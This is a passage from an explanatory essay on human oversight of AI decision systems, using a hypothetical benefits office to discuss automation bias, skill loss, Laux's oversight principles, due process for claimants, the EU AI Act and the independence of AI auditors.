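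Most of these participants knew they were in a study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial tasks. A caseworker with 80 files to finish before she collects her children may behave quite differently from a doctor assessing six invented patients in a study.

### Will the overseers forget how to do the job?

The caseworker can only notice that a recommendation is wrong if she knows how to decide a claim herself. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set everyone three more problems. Those who had used it did worse on those three and gave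 up more easily.

People who have help may also seem more capable than they are. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Those who had asked did worse alone than their scores with AI suggested. Since people chose whether to ask, those who did may already have been weaker at the puzzles. But a manager who sees only a caseworker's results with the software could still overestimate how well the caseworker would do without it.

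Neither experiment shows that people lose a skill they have used for years. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Experienced doctors found these growths in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that other researchers dispute this result because only 19 doctors took part, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that the recent experiments don't establish lasting loss of skill.

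While researchers argue about this, the office can take a precaution that requires little extra work. Each caseworker could decide one claim in ten before she sees the system's recommendation. This keeps her in practice, and any claims on which she and the system disagree are worth having someone else review.

### Six principles at the benefits office

Laux wrote his six principles, a shorter version of Sztompka's twelve, mainly for public bodies that use AI.

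The first is justification, which means the office has to show that its overseers can do the job before it relies on them. Green proposed that public bodies write a report justifying any such system and support their plan for human oversight with experiments. The office could give its caseworkers 500 old claims with known answers, attach wrong recommendations to 100 of them, and measure c and f. Caseworkers may resent being tested, but they will probably resent it less if the rule covers everyone, including managers.

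Such tests work only where people agree on the right answer. There is a right answer about whether Ruth earned £1,900 in March, but fairness is harder to test. Laux warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about values. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a recruitment system whose developer considers it fair if women's chance of an interview is at least 80% of men's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the figure is 75%, and the system fails. Yet one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer could reasonably decide that nothing was wrong.

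Periodical mandates limit how long an auditor can serve. Suppose an auditor earns £200,000 a year from the company that sells the office its system, and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If reporting a serious fault gives him a 50% chance of losing the contract, reporting it costs him £500,000 on average. If he keeps quiet, he has a 10% chance of being found out and losing £1 million, which costs him £100,000 on average. He therefore has a strong financial reason to say nothing. If the rules end his mandate this year whatever he reports, he loses no future fees by reporting the fault.

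Rotation also wastes expertise, as Laux admits. Suppose a new auditor finds 50% of the faults and reports them all, while one who has known the system for years finds 80%. The experienced auditor still exposes more faults if he reports more than five-eighths of those he finds. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence for every auditor.

Collective decisions guard against one corrupt overseer, and they can also be more accurate if the members make different mistakes. The effect on accuracy depends on the voting rule, as the illustrative figures for the benefits office show.

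| Who can overturn a recommendation | Mistakes caught | New mistakes | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| One caseworker | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| Either of two caseworkers | 320 | 376 | 556 |
| Two caseworkers who agree | 80 | 4 | 424 |
| Any two of three caseworkers | 176 | 11 | 335 |

A majority of three does best because it catches nearly as many mistakes as one caseworker and makes very few of its own. This fits Laux's view that a group of two is almost always too small to benefit from combining its members' judgements. But the third caseworker costs another salary, and the figures are based on the assumption that the three make mistakes independently. If they all read the same confident recommendation first, they may all believe it, so they should write down their own views before they see it or talk to each other. Laux also points out that groups can make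 their members' errors worse.

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* covers systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, and requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Either person can prevent a wrongful arrest by refusing to confirm, so if each independently spots 40% of false matches, together they stop 64%. However, European or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, which have the power to lock up the wrong person.

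The principle of limited competence gives each institution legal authority ("competence") over a narrow job. The office would run the system, the auditor would test it and the tribunal would hear appeals. The auditor could report that the system miscounts irregular wages, but couldn't decide who deserves benefits. Laux thinks that whichever body understands AI best may gradually gain power, because the others will defer to it. He would like several bodies with similar expertise to check each other, and suggests that competition between them might work. His example is Airbus and Boeing, which competed over whether automation should be able to overrule the pilot. But airlines want safe planes, whereas a developer may want a lenient auditor. Competition between auditors will probably reward leniency unless somebody other than the developer chooses the auditor.

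Justiciability means that Ruth can appeal, and accountability means that overseers answer for their failures. Laux considers making overseers legally liable, as doctors are for negligence. The office would have to do this carefully, because a caseworker who is liable for missing a fraud but faces no penalty for refusing an honest family will refuse more families.

Transparency should cover the overseers as well as the software. Laux cites evidence that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, which gives organisations a reason to exaggerate the human's role. If the office gives a caseworker 800 files in an eight-hour day, she has 36 seconds for each, and Ruth should be able to find this out. Publishing how often caseworkers overturn recommendations is less useful than it looks, because a high count can include many mistakes. In the first example, 190 of the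 390 recommendations the caseworker overturned were right. The office should also publish the results of its tests, in terms that people without technical training can follow.

Laux expects his principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. He also doubts that anyone can predict how well overseers perform across all kinds of AI, so each office would have to test its own overseers.

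### Giving the claimant a hearing

Ruth has more reason than anyone at the office to look for a mistake in her file. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Sonia Katyal (2022) wants to build due process and judicial review into the use of AI, so that people like Ruth can find out why a system decided against them and challenge the decision.

Katyal builds on John Hart Ely's argument that courts should step in when the political process shuts out a minority. She thinks AI can shut people out in a similar way. If a system learns from records that include few members of a minority, its predictions about them may be poor. If it learns from the records of an industry that has always promoted men, it may predict that men will have better careers. In Ely's theory, judges sometimes have to consider how a law affects people whom legislators ignored. Katyal wants independent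 reviewers to do the same for people whom the data leaves out, and proposes quasi-judicial bodies for cases that would be hard to bring to court.

Courts have already ruled on some challenges to algorithmic decisions. In West Virginia, a state contractor began using a secret algorithm, and a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities saw her Medicaid funding fall from $130,000 to $72,000. She could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court agreed that the state had denied her due process, since nobody had told her which factors the algorithm used or why it had reached this result. In Houston, twelve teachers lost their jobs after a private company's software scored their performance. Experts who had seen the source code concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The court sided with the teachers, and the case settled a few months later.

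At the benefits office, due process would begin with the letter Ruth receives. If it gives only "failure to cooperate" as the reason, she has nothing specific to dispute. If the letter says she earned £3,800 in March, she can reply that her employer paid her on the 1st and again on the 31st, and that the second payment was April's wages. An official who has not seen the software's recommendation would then recalculate her claim, and the office would keep paying her until he finished. If the software can't produce the figures behind a refusal, the office shouldn't use it to refuse people.

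But appeals miss many mistakes. People the office overpays rarely complain. If 245 of the 490 wrong decisions are refusals and a fifth of those refused claimants appeal, the tribunal hears about only 49 mistakes. Ruth also can't tell from her own letter whether the system refuses Black claimants more often than white ones. So the office still needs auditors who can compare files.

Katyal insists that the reviewer must be separate from the system under review, but her example is less convincing than the principle. European data protection law requires a written assessment before anyone processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The "controller" of the data prepares it, and Katyal compares the controller to a judge. But the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here would be the benefits office. The office would be judging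 its own system, much as if the mayor heard Ruth's appeal against his own stadium.

### Who hires the checker?

Madison wanted no branch of government to depend on another for its pay. A simple way to test any scheme for overseeing AI is therefore to ask who appoints, pays and can dismiss the overseer.

The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education, credit scoring and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in the summer of 2026 to postpone the requirement to these dates.

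Under the Act, the organisation that uses a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the example, the benefits office hires and pays the caseworker and can dismiss her. Even with full authority to overrule the software, she may hesitate because her manager bought it to save money. An outside auditor would be in a better position, but Laux noted that under the draft Act, developers could rely on internal checks or choose their own auditors.

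Laux and Ruschemeier find another weakness in the rules for high-risk systems. A developer can avoid these rules by deciding for itself that a system in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk, and no authority reviews that decision before the launch. A developer may do this, for example, when the system isn't meant to replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed. Automation bias makes this exception risky, since people may defer to a system that was only meant to support them.

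The Act mentions automation bias, but developers only have to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that developers will just put a warning in the manual. Flawed suggestions misled the doctors in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training. It would also be hard to prove that bias affected a particular decision, because a caseworker can approve one bad refusal for many reasons. An expert could instead look for patterns, such as 200 approvals in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and argue that organisations using AI should share the duty to prevent bias, since they control the workload. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that "effective" oversight is still difficult to define. The benefits office could simply count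 oversight as effective if it leaves fewer people with the wrong decision.

In the United States, much of the oversight of the most advanced systems rests on promises. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If a company can abandon the accord when it dislikes the auditor's findings, even a highly skilled external auditor stays only as long as the company wants.

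Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work in the building can learn much more than auditors who visit once a year, because when a test fails they can ask an engineer why that same day. But they may also come to like the engineers they work alongside, as the nursery inspector may come to like the manager. The pledges are also voluntary, so the companies can withdraw them.

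Illinois's audit law has an advantage over such pledges because a company can't withdraw from it. But making audits compulsory doesn't make the auditor independent. If the company still chooses and pays the auditor, he has the same £500,000 reason to keep quiet.

A stronger scheme would have AI companies pay into a common fund, from which a public body would pay the evaluators. This body would also assign evaluators to companies for fixed terms long enough to learn the systems, and could dismiss them only for misconduct or incompetence. It would need oversight itself, and staff who understand AI well enough to recognise a good evaluator. The evaluators would also need the right to publish their findings, since a company that can't dismiss them could otherwise ignore them.
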